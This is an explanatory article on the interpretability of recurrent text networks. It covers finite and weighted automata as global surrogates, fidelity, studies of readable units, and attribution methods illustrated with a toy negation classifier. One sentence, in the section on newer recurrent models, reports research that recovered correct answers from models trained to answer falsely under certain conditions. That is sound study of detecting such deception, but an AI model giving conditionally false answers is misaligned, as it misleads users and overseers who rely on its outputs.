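# Why recurrent networks for text are hard to interpret, and what finite automata offer as global explanations

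## What are recurrent networks, finite automata and surrogate explanations?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal vector after each symbol. For text, the symbols are usually words, and the vector holds whatever the network carries forward from the words so far. These networks led machine translation from about 2014 to 2017, and people have also used them to sort reviews, transcribe speech and predict the next word. A finite automaton also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but it has a limited number of states. If there are few enough states, a person can draw them as circles, with arrows for the symbols that lead from one to another. Because nobody can draw a trained network that way, researchers since the early 1990s have tried to build automata that give nearly the same outputs as a trained network, in order to study the automaton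 instead.

### The recurrent network

The alphabet of a model is the set of symbols it can read, which for text usually means its vocabulary. Each word enters the network as a vector x_t, where t is the word's position in the text. The network starts from a fixed vector h_0 and then applies the same function f at every word:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

The vector h_t is the hidden state, and a second function, p, turns it into an output, p(h_t). *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a recurrent network by these two functions and the spaces they work on. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the design as a different way of representing time, in which the order of the updates represents word order.

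In the simplest version, f computes h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b). Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, and tanh keeps every component of h_t between −1 and 1. Because W is a full matrix, every component of the old hidden state can influence every component of the new one.

By this definition, the prefix (the part of a sequence read so far) can affect later outputs only through the hidden state h_t. If two different prefixes lead to the same hidden state, the network will therefore treat every continuation of them identically, which is very important for automata.

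The simple version has trouble with long texts because each step rewrites the whole vector and traces of early words fade. The training signal also fades on its way back to those words. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, addresses this with gates. Mueller (2026), in *Neural Sequence Modeling*, describes a gate as a learned mechanism that filters or transmits information. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at every word and multiplies, component by component, with another vector. An LSTM has a second internal vector, the cell c_t, and three gates. The forget gate scales the old cell, the input gate scales the new content computed at the current word, and the sum of the two products is the new cell. The output gate then scales tanh(c_t) to give h_t. Where the forget gate stays near 1 and the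 input gate near 0, a component of the cell passes through many words almost unchanged. Both c_t and h_t carry over to the next step, so together they form the full state of the LSTM. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a later, simpler design with a single vector, in which one gate sets the mix of old and new content and another controls how much of the old state enters the new content.

The network's purpose depends on p. In a text classifier, p gives a probability for each of a few labels, such as positive and negative, and the user looks at the output after the last word. But p works on every hidden state, and Wei and colleagues record the output after each prefix, a sequence they call the output trace. In a language model, p gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence, up to and including a marker for its end, gives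 the probability of the whole sentence. Mueller shows that a classifier becomes a language model when its output layer is replaced with one the size of the vocabulary, though it then needs training on the new task. Copying a classifier means matching a handful of numbers per prefix, while copying a language model often means matching tens of thousands.

### Where recurrent designs stand beside transformers

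Transformers took over most work with text after 2017. A transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and uses an operation called attention to compute, at every step, how much to draw on each record. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rapid switch largely to training speed. Attention processes all positions of a text at once, whereas a classical recurrent network has to finish computing state h_1 before it can begin h_2.

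When a model is in use, attention needs more memory as the text grows because it stores more records. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. At about 32,000 tokens, standard attention stores 268.4 million numbers, while the paper's recurrent layer stores 0.55 million at any length. Because their storage is fixed in size, recurrent layers do poorly on tasks that require copying or recalling exact material from earlier in the text.

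So developers have begun to combine recurrent layers with attention layers. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven high-scoring open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) as of September 22, 2026. Five contain recurrent layers, about three for every attention layer, and all eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens in some way. The survey comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for three of the five. Merrill and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of what recurrent layers contribute. Their hybrid matched a closely similar transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after 49% fewer training tokens. It was behind on code at the end of the main training run but caught up in the next stage.

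Unlike LSTMs, these newer layers have an update that is linear in the state. It has the form h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, where A_t and B_t may depend on the current input but not on the previous state. This restriction makes parallel training easy. The layers may also go by a name that doesn't show they are recurrent. For example, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) uses "linear attention" for every layer type with a fixed-size recurrent state.

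Classical nonlinear networks are also still being developed. Danieli and colleagues found a way to train them in parallel and built LSTM and GRU variants with about 7 billion parameters. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 9.16 and 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer of similar size and 8.62 for Mamba2, a linear recurrent model. They had to simplify the cells so that no component of the state mixes with its neighbours within the recurrence. None of the eleven models in the Alibaba comparison uses a classical cell.

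The work on automata mostly concerns small, classical networks. The networks in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) had two GRU layers of 30, 50 or 120 units.

### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a transition function δ and a set of accepting states. Given a state and a symbol, δ returns exactly one next state. The automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, and rejects the sequence otherwise.

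A simple automaton over the alphabet {a, b} has two states, Even and Odd. The symbol "a" switches between them and "b" leaves the state unchanged. If Even is both the start state and the only accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the strings with an even number of a's, however long they are. Researchers use this problem, called parity, to test sequence models. In trials with one-layer models, Danieli and colleagues got 100% accuracy from their LSTM and GRU cells, but 53% from a transformer and 51% from Mamba2, both about what guessing would give.

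A DFA updates its state by q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where σ_t is the symbol at position t. A recurrent network's update has the same form, but its state can be any of an enormous number of vectors, whereas a DFA's state comes from a short list.

A DFA can only say yes or no, and Ayache and colleagues count this as a serious limitation of the earlier work on extraction, since people seldom train recurrent networks for a bare yes or no. A weighted finite automaton, or WFA, gives each sequence a number instead. It has a start vector with one entry per state, an end vector with one entry per state, and a transition matrix for each symbol. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix M_σ is the weight with which the symbol σ leads from state i to state j. The value of a string σ_1 σ_2 … σ_m is the product

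A(σ_1 σ_2 … σ_m) = start · M_{σ_1} · M_{σ_2} · … · M_{σ_m} · end

Ayache and colleagues illustrate this with two states and the alphabet {a, b}:

| Part of the automaton | Value |
|---|---|
| Start vector | (1, 0) |
| M_a | rows (1/2, 1/6) and (0, 1/4) |
| M_b | rows (0, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/4) |
| End vector | (0, 1/4) |

The value of "ab" is the product of the start vector, M_a, M_b and the end vector, multiplied from left to right. The start vector (1, 0) times M_a gives the top row of M_a, (1/2, 1/6). Multiplying that by M_b gives 1/2 · 0 + 1/6 · 1/4 = 1/24 for the first state and 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/6 · 1/4 = 5/24 for the second. The end vector weights the first state by 0 and the second by 1/4, so the value is 1/4 · 5/24 = 5/96.

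Following the arrows gives the same number. Only the second state has a nonzero end weight, and two paths lead there on "ab". One path stays in the first state on "a" and crosses on "b", with weight 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/4 = 4/96. The other crosses on "a" and stays in the second state on "b", with weight 1/6 · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/96. The matrix product adds the weights of all such paths, which gives 5/96. The order of the letters matters because matrices do not commute in general. For example, "ba" gets 2/96.

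In this automaton, the weights that leave each state, together with its end weight, add up to 1, so the automaton defines a probability distribution over all finite strings of a's and b's. The string "ab" has a probability of about 5.2%. The automaton can also serve as a small language model. After "a", the entries of the running vector (1/2, 1/6) add up to 2/3, the probability that a string begins with "a". After "ab", they add up to 1/4, so the probability that "b" follows an initial "a" is 1/4 divided by 2/3, or 3/8.

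A DFA is the special case in which the start vector and every row of every matrix contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, with an end vector of 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. The running vector then always points to one state. In a general WFA it can spread over several states at once, with any real weights, and it may pass through endlessly many different values as the string grows. What is finite is the number of states. (Seen this way, a WFA is a small linear recurrent network with one matrix per word.)

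The weights can mean different things, depending on how they are calculated. Ayache and colleagues calculate theirs algebraically from a network's outputs on chosen strings, and the individual entries need not be probabilities. Wei and colleagues group similar outputs of the network into abstract states and count how often each word leads from one state to another. Their end vector holds the average label probabilities for each state, so the automaton gives a sentence a probability for every label.

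### The negation example

A toy review classifier illustrates these definitions. It is made up, not taken from a trained network. It has four states, each with a score: Start has 0, Pending −0.2, Positive +1 and Negative −1. The classifier is in Pending when it has read "not" but has not yet read an opinion word after it. Pending's score is slightly negative because "not" on its own leans negative. The table gives the next state for each combination of state and word.

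| State (score) | "not" | "good" | "bad" | any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0) | Pending | Positive | Negative | Start |
| Pending (−0.2) | Pending | Negative | Positive | Pending |
| Positive (+1) | Pending | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Negative (−1) | Pending | Positive | Negative | Negative |

When the classifier reads "the plot was not good", it stays in Start for the first three words, moves to Pending at "not" and ends in Negative at "good". The scores after each word are 0, 0, 0, −0.2 and −1. "Not very good" also ends at −1, because the classifier stays in Pending when it reads "very".

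Anyone can see the automaton's mistakes in its table. It classifies "not long but good" as negative because "not" reverses the next opinion word, however far away that word is. It classifies "bad script, good acting" as positive and "good acting, bad script" as negative because the last opinion word determines the result. The table's sixteen cells and the four scores make up the whole automaton, so they account for all its mistakes.

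If the automaton is written as a WFA with the states in the order of the table, its start vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) and its end vector is (0, −0.2, 1, −1). Every row of the matrix for "not" has its 1 in the second column, and any word that leaves the state unchanged has the identity matrix. For "not good", the running vector starts at (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) after "not" and (0, 0, 0, 1) after "good", and its product with the end vector is then −1.

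The example also becomes a DFA if we accept every text whose score is above zero. Positive is then the only accepting state. Start and Negative merge because both reject, and any continuation gives the same result from either. The DFA needs only three states, but it no longer distinguishes a text without any opinion from a hostile one.

### Local attribution, global surrogate and fidelity

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes global from local interpretability. A model is globally interpretable if a person can follow its whole logic to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision.

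A local attribution explains one prediction by giving each input word a score for its contribution. "The plot was not good" gets five scores, and another sentence needs a new set even if it shares most of the words. These explanations are appealing because they are easy to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) suggests that laypeople may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features than with a small probabilistic network that a specialist could read. Methods differ in how they compute the scores.

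A global surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate a network on all inputs of interest and studied in its place. It learns from the network's outputs, whether or not they are correct. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), for example, used sparse decision trees and sums of one-variable functions as surrogates. For models that read sequences, the surrogate can be an automaton, and building one from a trained network is called extraction.

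Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. For a classifier, it is usually the share of inputs on which both give the same label. Guidotti and colleagues point out that the ordinary measures of accuracy can be used to calculate fidelity, with the network's answers in place of the true ones. Fidelity is easy to confuse with the surrogate's own accuracy. Suppose a network with two labels classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and a surrogate agrees with it on 950. The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the 50 disagreements are on reviews that the network got right. When the outputs are numbers, such as a language model's probabilities, fidelity is measured by the distance between the surrogate's outputs and the network's.

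The stated set of inputs matters because a surrogate can agree closely with a model around one input and poorly elsewhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* warns that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. Average agreement can also hide differences between subgroups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* measured the agreement of its global surrogates by subgroup and found gaps ranging from 0 to 13.5%.

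Some writers use "fidelity" in a stronger sense. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as the agreement of an explanation with the mechanisms inside the model. For extracted automata, fidelity usually measures whether the outputs agree, so a high value doesn't show that the network works the same way inside. If "not" always came directly before "good" or "bad" in a thousand reviews, a network could match the automaton in the negation example on every review by treating "not good" and "not bad" as fixed phrases. Because nothing in that network would carry a "not" across other words, the two would give different outputs for "not very good".

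## Why is it hard to tell what a recurrent network has learned from text?

Anyone with a trained network's files can print all of its weights and, for any text, every hidden state. Turning those numbers into a statement about words, such as "'not' reverses the meaning of the next opinion word", is hard, partly because of how the network stores information and partly because there are so many different texts. Researchers have found some units, or single components of the hidden state, that are surprisingly easy to interpret, but they disagree about how much such a unit explains.

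### Each unit responds to many words

The output layer multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds up the results, so it can use information stored in a combination of units just as well as information stored in a single unit.

Suppose a network with two units has to keep track of whether a review is positive (s = 1) or negative (s = −1), and whether it is about a book (t = 1) or a film (t = −1). It could store u_1 = (s + t)/2 and u_2 = (s − t)/2. The output layer can then recover the sentiment exactly as u_1 + u_2 and the topic as u_1 − u_2. But u_1 by itself is 1 for positive book reviews, −1 for negative film reviews and 0 for all others, which doesn't match any concept people have a name for. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, which are as good here as they would be with one unit for each concept.

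Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this kind of mixing in real networks. Their visual tool, RNNVis, measures how much each unit changes on average when the network reads a given word. Nearly every word changed almost every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to a set of words. The averages still had some order. In an LSTM with 600 units per layer, trained on newspaper text, "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of change, and "for" produced a very different one. In a smaller LSTM, two units both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

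Later work on neural networks calls units polysemantic if they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from one possible cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The two-unit network above is polysemantic without superposition, since it has as many units as features but its features don't line up with its units. A change of coordinates would make that network perfectly readable by giving each feature its own unit, which is impossible when there are more features than units.

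### The same word does different things in different states

In the negation example, "good" moves the classifier from Start to Positive and raises the score by 1. It moves the classifier from Pending to Negative and lowers the score by 0.8. It changes nothing in Positive, and it raises the score by 2 in Negative. If the four states were equally common, the average effect would be +0.55, which doesn't match the effect in any of them. RNNVis computes averages of this kind. Ming and colleagues chose them because the response to a word varies with the previous hidden state and they wanted a more stable measure.

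A trained network has no short list of states to go through one by one. In the simple recurrent network, a word adds a fixed amount to the value inside the tanh, but the effect on the unit's output depends on what that value already was. Adding 1 moves the output from 0 to 0.76 if the value was 0, but only from 0.96 to 0.995 if it was 2. In an LSTM or GRU, the effect of a word depends more strongly on the old state, because the network computes its gates from both the word and the old state and then multiplies other values by those gates.

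Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units on short restaurant reviews, then compared its response to "though" in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" and in the same two clauses in the opposite order. The units that respond to negative words changed much more at "though" in the first sentence, where it followed praise. They conclude that the GRU had learned to treat the word according to its context. That may well be right, but the two sentences put the network into different states before "though", so some difference was bound to appear. We can't work out from one pair of sentences what rule relates the network's state to the word's effect, or whether any such rule is short enough to write down.

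### One vector has to hold the whole prefix

After three words, the hidden state is f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3). If the update were linear, say h_t = W h_{t−1} + U x_t with a starting state of zero, we could multiply this out:

h_3 = W²U x_1 + WU x_2 + U x_3

When a recurrent network applies a tanh at each step, its state can't be split into a sum with a separate term for each word. Without the tanh, it could be, and we could look at each term separately. With it, the state after the twentieth word can depend on all twenty words and their order, and nothing in the vector marks which part came from which word.

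In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), Hasani, Amini and colleagues describe the dynamics of an LSTM as hard to formulate analytically. They point in particular to observability, which is whether some input sequence would produce different outputs from two different starting states. This is easy to check for a small automaton, as the merger of Start and Negative in the negation example showed. Hasani and colleagues could not settle it for an LSTM, so they took single cells out of trained networks and fed them simple signals, such as a sudden step or a sine wave, to measure how quickly and how strongly each cell reacts. This sorts cells into fast and slow ones, which is more useful for sensor data than for text, where the inputs are words and much of what a cell does depends on the cells around it.

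### Nobody can list the behaviour

Recording what a network does with every possible text, instead of studying its internals, is impractical because there are too many texts. With a vocabulary of V words, there are V^n different prefixes of length n. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studies a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives 125 trillion prefixes of three words. A computer that processed a million prefixes per second would need about four years for those and about 200,000 years for the prefixes of four words. There are roughly 10^47 prefixes of ten words.

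Most of these are gibberish, so the count overstates the problem somewhat. But if only ten words could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10^20 reviews of twenty words. Any test set is a tiny sample of these, and because most words are rare, it leaves out many combinations of a word and a context.

We can understand a system even when it has a large number of possible inputs. The parity automaton, for example, accepts or rejects infinitely many strings, but we understand it completely because we know that all prefixes with an even number of a's are equivalent. For a trained network, we don't know in advance which prefixes it treats alike, and the other difficulties stop us from reading that off the hidden states.

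### Cells for quotes, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) made the best-known attempt to interpret single units, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained networks to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). Then they coloured the text by the value of one LSTM cell at a time and looked for patterns.

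Some cells followed very clear patterns. One started each line at a high value and decayed slowly until the next line break, so it tracked line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the brackets after an "if" in the code, and one grew stronger as the code was indented further. During training, the error signal reached back no more than 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

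Karpathy and colleagues also tested whether the networks use distant information by comparing them with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 1.077, against 1.195 for the 20-character model. The LSTM's advantage was especially large on line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in that text. On closing braces in the code, it was only slightly ahead when the matching brace was within 20 characters, and clearly ahead at longer distances. The state must therefore hold information about line length and open brackets. But the researchers didn't remove or change the particular cells in the pictures, so we can't tell from these tests whether the network depends on those cells.

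Karpathy and his colleagues also did not report how many cells are readable. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% are, and he could not interpret a large portion of the rest. The readable cells mostly track punctuation and layout, which have sharp beginnings and ends. The researchers learned more about how the LSTM handles words by counting its errors. For instance, if it failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared, it nearly always failed in the same way the second time, even a few words later. It had not learned the general rule that a recent word is likely to appear again, and colouring the cells would not have revealed this.

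*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for looking at several units together. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches the data for other passages in which the same units are on. In an LSTM trained only to predict the next word in newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase brought up almost only other noun phrases. A separate statistical analysis confirmed that the on-off patterns of noun phrases and verb phrases are largely distinct.

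Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in networks trained on text rarely had a clear meaning, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. In a network trained on chord sequences from pop songs, single units followed whole standard progressions, which they attribute to the more regular structure of the data. Networks with more than 500 units were hard to view as a whole. They also say that their tool can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

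Pictures like these can still help in practice. When Ming and colleagues looked at their restaurant-review GRU, common negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display because the training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. Finding words that the network doesn't respond to is much easier, though, than finding the rule by which it combines words.

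### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a unit that tracks sentiment, which is much more abstract than quotation marks. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units solely to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used its final state as input to a simple classifier of IMDB film reviews. All 4,096 units together gave an accuracy of 92.88%, and a single unit with a threshold gave 92.30%.

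Radford and colleagues inferred that the model keeps almost all its information about sentiment in this one unit. When they held the unit at 1 while the model wrote reviews, the reviews were positive. When they held it at −1, the reviews were mostly negative, with some positive sentences mixed in. This is better evidence than a coloured text, because it shows that the unit affects what the model writes. However, OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, notes weaker results on long documents and on text unlike reviews, and calls the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear".

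Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the inference directly in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, using the published weights. They trained classifiers with and without the sentiment unit on four sets of reviews, then added one word to the end of every test review. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. The first three sets contain short reviews, and IMDB has full-length ones.

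| What the classifier received | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All units except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All units, "Wonderful" added to each review | 52.17 | 57.22 | 77.06 | 91.16 |
| All units, "Terrible" added to each review | 72.16 | 59.52 | 48.01 | 90.69 |

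Removing the unit barely hurt performance, so the other units must hold nearly all of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, a thousand times, and trained a classifier on each draw. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford sentences.

The unit may still be important, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input before retraining the classifier, not from the network. The result of holding its value fixed while the network writes text still stands. Their experiment does show that we can't conclude sentiment is stored in this unit just because the unit is enough to predict it, since the thousands of other units can also be enough.

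The last two rows of the table are more directly relevant to explanation. Adding one word to the end of the Stanford sentences lowered accuracy to about 52%, close to guessing. One added word had little effect on the long IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered accuracy to 50.3%. Averaging the state over the whole review, instead of using only the last state, largely removed this weakness but somewhat lowered accuracy on unmodified short reviews. In the negation example, a similar flaw is plain from the table, but Donnelly and Roegiest had to suspect this one and then design a test for it, two years after the unit became famous.

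### The units for singular and plural

Lakretz and colleagues give the most complete account of readable units in a recurrent language model. They studied how an LSTM chooses the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia, with no special training on grammar. They counted it as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

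They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured the accuracy again. Removing either of two units caused a large drop. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like the one above fell from 92% to 48%. Without unit 988, it fell from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with singular and plural swapped, such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". Each unit mattered for only one grammatical number, so unit 776 carries "plural" and unit 988 carries "singular".

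To find out what makes these units hold their value, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units from which they could predict the depth of the sentence structure. They found that unit 1150 stays active from the subject to its verb and then drops sharply. Its connections to the two number units are extreme compared with all others in the network. They push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their content. While unit 1150 is active, the noun "car" can't overwrite the plural of "boys". Once its activity drops, the number units can take in the number of a new subject.

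This fully counts as an explanation because it specifies what information is stored, what protects it and for how long, and because the results of the deletions matched its predictions. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated the main results in models trained from other random starting points.

But the network also has a second way to choose the verb's number. In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", deleting any single unit did no harm. Other units also carry the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject, and accuracy on easy sentences dropped only when Lakretz and colleagues deleted ten of these together. They also noticed that the two long-distance units, 776 and 988, were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb. They guess that the other units had interfered. Someone who looked only at units 776 and 988 in those sentences would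 have wrongly predicted that the network would choose the correct verb.

### From a readable unit to an explanation

A readable unit is a bit like the score column in the negation example. The scores alone would show us that the classifier tracks sentiment, but we would need the transitions to know that "not" applies to the next opinion word, however far away it is. Radford and colleagues found a unit that tracks sentiment very well, but they did not find the transition table.

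Researchers who find such units are usually more hopeful about interpreting the network, with some reason. Training produced units for quotes, sentiment and number without being designed to, so it may produce units for much else, and the hidden state may be a mixture of parts that patient work can separate. Lakretz and colleagues did use such units to explain how a network updates its state, at least for one rule of grammar. Information spread over many units can also be interpretable, because a direction that combines them is no harder to use than a single unit once someone has found it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found one such direction in later models that captures most of the sentiment in a range of tasks, and interventions showed that it has a causal effect on the models' behaviour.

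The hopeful conclusion holds best for questions that someone already knows to ask. Lakretz and colleagues knew that English verbs agree with their subjects, so they built test sentences from small pools of words (20 nouns and 15 verbs, for instance) and looked for units that matter for agreement. Deleting units gave a clear answer because the feature they tested, grammatical number, is either singular or plural, and the correct verb form is never in doubt. We can't tell from their work what else the 1,300 units do, and someone checking whether a review classifier has learned an unexpected pattern has no known rule like agreement to start from.

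### Newer recurrent language models

Most of this evidence comes from LSTMs and GRUs. The linear update of newer recurrent layers, h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, removes part of the difficulty. With a starting state of zero, the state after three words is

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

so each position again has its own term, and we can calculate how much of it survives. The catch is that this holds within one layer. A large model stacks dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and from the second layer on, the input at each position is already a mixture of the words before it. The terms then belong to positions in the text and no longer to single words. The information can still be spread over many units, and the number of possible prefixes is as large as ever.

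In the simplified LSTM and GRU cells of Danieli and colleagues, each unit's recurrence doesn't depend on the other units. Given the inputs to a layer, one could therefore follow a single unit through a whole text without looking at the others, which is impossible in a classical LSTM.

Some tools made for transformers also work on recurrent models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models. The first steers what a model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations. The second, the tuned lens, translates the activations of a middle layer into a prediction of the next word, which shows how the prediction forms from layer to layer. They used the third to try to recover correct answers from the activations of models they had trained to answer falsely under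 certain conditions. Most of this worked, and they improved some of the methods by using the recurrent state, which holds information from all the text read so far in one place.

These tools treat activations as directions in a space, much as the later work on sentiment does, so they don't depend on finding an interpretable unit. They can show that a piece of information is present at some point in a text, or that changing it changes the output. But to learn how the next word will alter that information, one still has to run the network on that word from each state where it might occur.

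## What do word-by-word attributions explain, and what do they leave out?

Local attribution measures how much each word in a single text contributed to the network's output, which is narrower than explaining what the network has learned. The result is one number per word, however many units the network has. A word's contribution is always relative to some version of the text without it, so we have to decide what that version looks like. We also have to decide how to divide an effect that two words have only in combination. The common methods differ on both points, and sometimes the choice changes even the sign of a word's score.

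### Taking words out

The simplest method, occlusion or leave-one-out, replaces one word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and subtracts the new output from the old one. In the negation example, taking "not" out of "not good" moves the score from −1 to +1, so "not" gets −2. Taking out "good" leaves "not", which scores −0.2, so "good" gets −0.8. The two scores add up to −2.8, although the output is −1, because each includes the whole joint effect of the two words.

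Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. We start from an empty text, add the words one at a time (each in its original position), and note how much the output changes when a given word arrives. The word's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders of arrival. If N is the set of words and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, the value of word i is

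φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of words that don't contain i. "Not good" has two words, so there are only two orders. The outputs we need are 0 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not", +1 for "good" and −1 for "not good".

| Order of arrival | Change due to "not" | Change due to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.2 | −0.8 |
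| "good", then "not" | −2 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.1 | +0.1 |

For "not bad", the changes due to "not" are −0.2 and +2, which average +0.9, and those due to "bad" are +1.2 and −1, which average +0.1.

Each pair of scores adds up to the right output, −1 for "not good" and +1 for "not bad". But "good" and "bad" get the same score, although swapping one for the other reverses the result. Neither pair shows that "not" reverses the next opinion word. A classifier that adds −1.1 for "not" and +0.1 for "good" would get the same scores on "not good" without reversing anything. The two texts together rule out that classifier, because it can't give "not" both −1.1 and +0.9. They don't rule out the network described earlier that treats "not good" and "not bad" as fixed phrases. That network gives the same output as the negation example for every version of both texts, so its Shapley values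 are identical.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into a general explanation method called SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because even a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in general. The usual approximations assume that the features are independent and the model is linear, but the words in a text depend on each other and a recurrent network is nonlinear.

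Attributions also depend on how we remove words. In the negation example, deleting a word gives the same result as replacing it with "the", because "the" leaves the state unchanged, but in the fixed-phrase network the results can differ. Suppose that network goes by the last opinion word unless "not" comes directly before it, so that "not very good" scores +1. If we delete absent words, removing "very" puts "not" next to "good" and lowers the score to −1, which gives "very" a Shapley value of +0.67. That value is 0 if we replace absent words with "the" instead.

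LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced, also removes words, but at random and often several at a time. It runs the network on a large sample of these mutilated texts, gives more weight to those that are closer to the original, and fits a linear model to the outputs:

f(z) ≈ w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_T z_T

Here z_t is 1 if word t is present and 0 if it isn't, and the coefficient w_t is the word's score. The fit favours models with few nonzero coefficients, to keep the explanation short. LIME needs only the network's outputs.

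"Not good" has only four versions, so we can fit the linear model by hand. With equal weights and no limit on the number of words, the coefficients are again −1.1 and +0.1, but the model misses each of the four outputs by 0.45. If the empty text gets almost no weight because it is furthest from the original, the coefficients approach −2 and −0.8, the same as for occlusion. The sign of the coefficient for "good" therefore depends on a weighting the user may never have checked. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines LIME and finds several sources of uncertainty in its fitting procedure.

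### Using the slope of the output

With access to the weights, we can calculate how the output responds to a small change in each word's vector. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the vector itself:

R_t = ∇_{x_t} f(x) · x_t

This estimates what occlusion would find, assuming the output changes linearly as the vector shrinks to zero. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for all the words, whereas occlusion needs a new run for each word.

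To compute slopes for the negation example, we need values between "absent" and "present". Let n and g be the amounts of "not" and "good", each from 0 to 1. The function f(n, g) = g − 0.2n − 1.8ng matches the output for all four versions of "not good". At the full text, where n = g = 1, its slopes are −2 and −0.8, which agrees with occlusion. In a trained network, slopes and occlusion can disagree widely. Where a tanh or a gate is close to its limit, the slope is nearly zero even if removing the word would change the output a lot.

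Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

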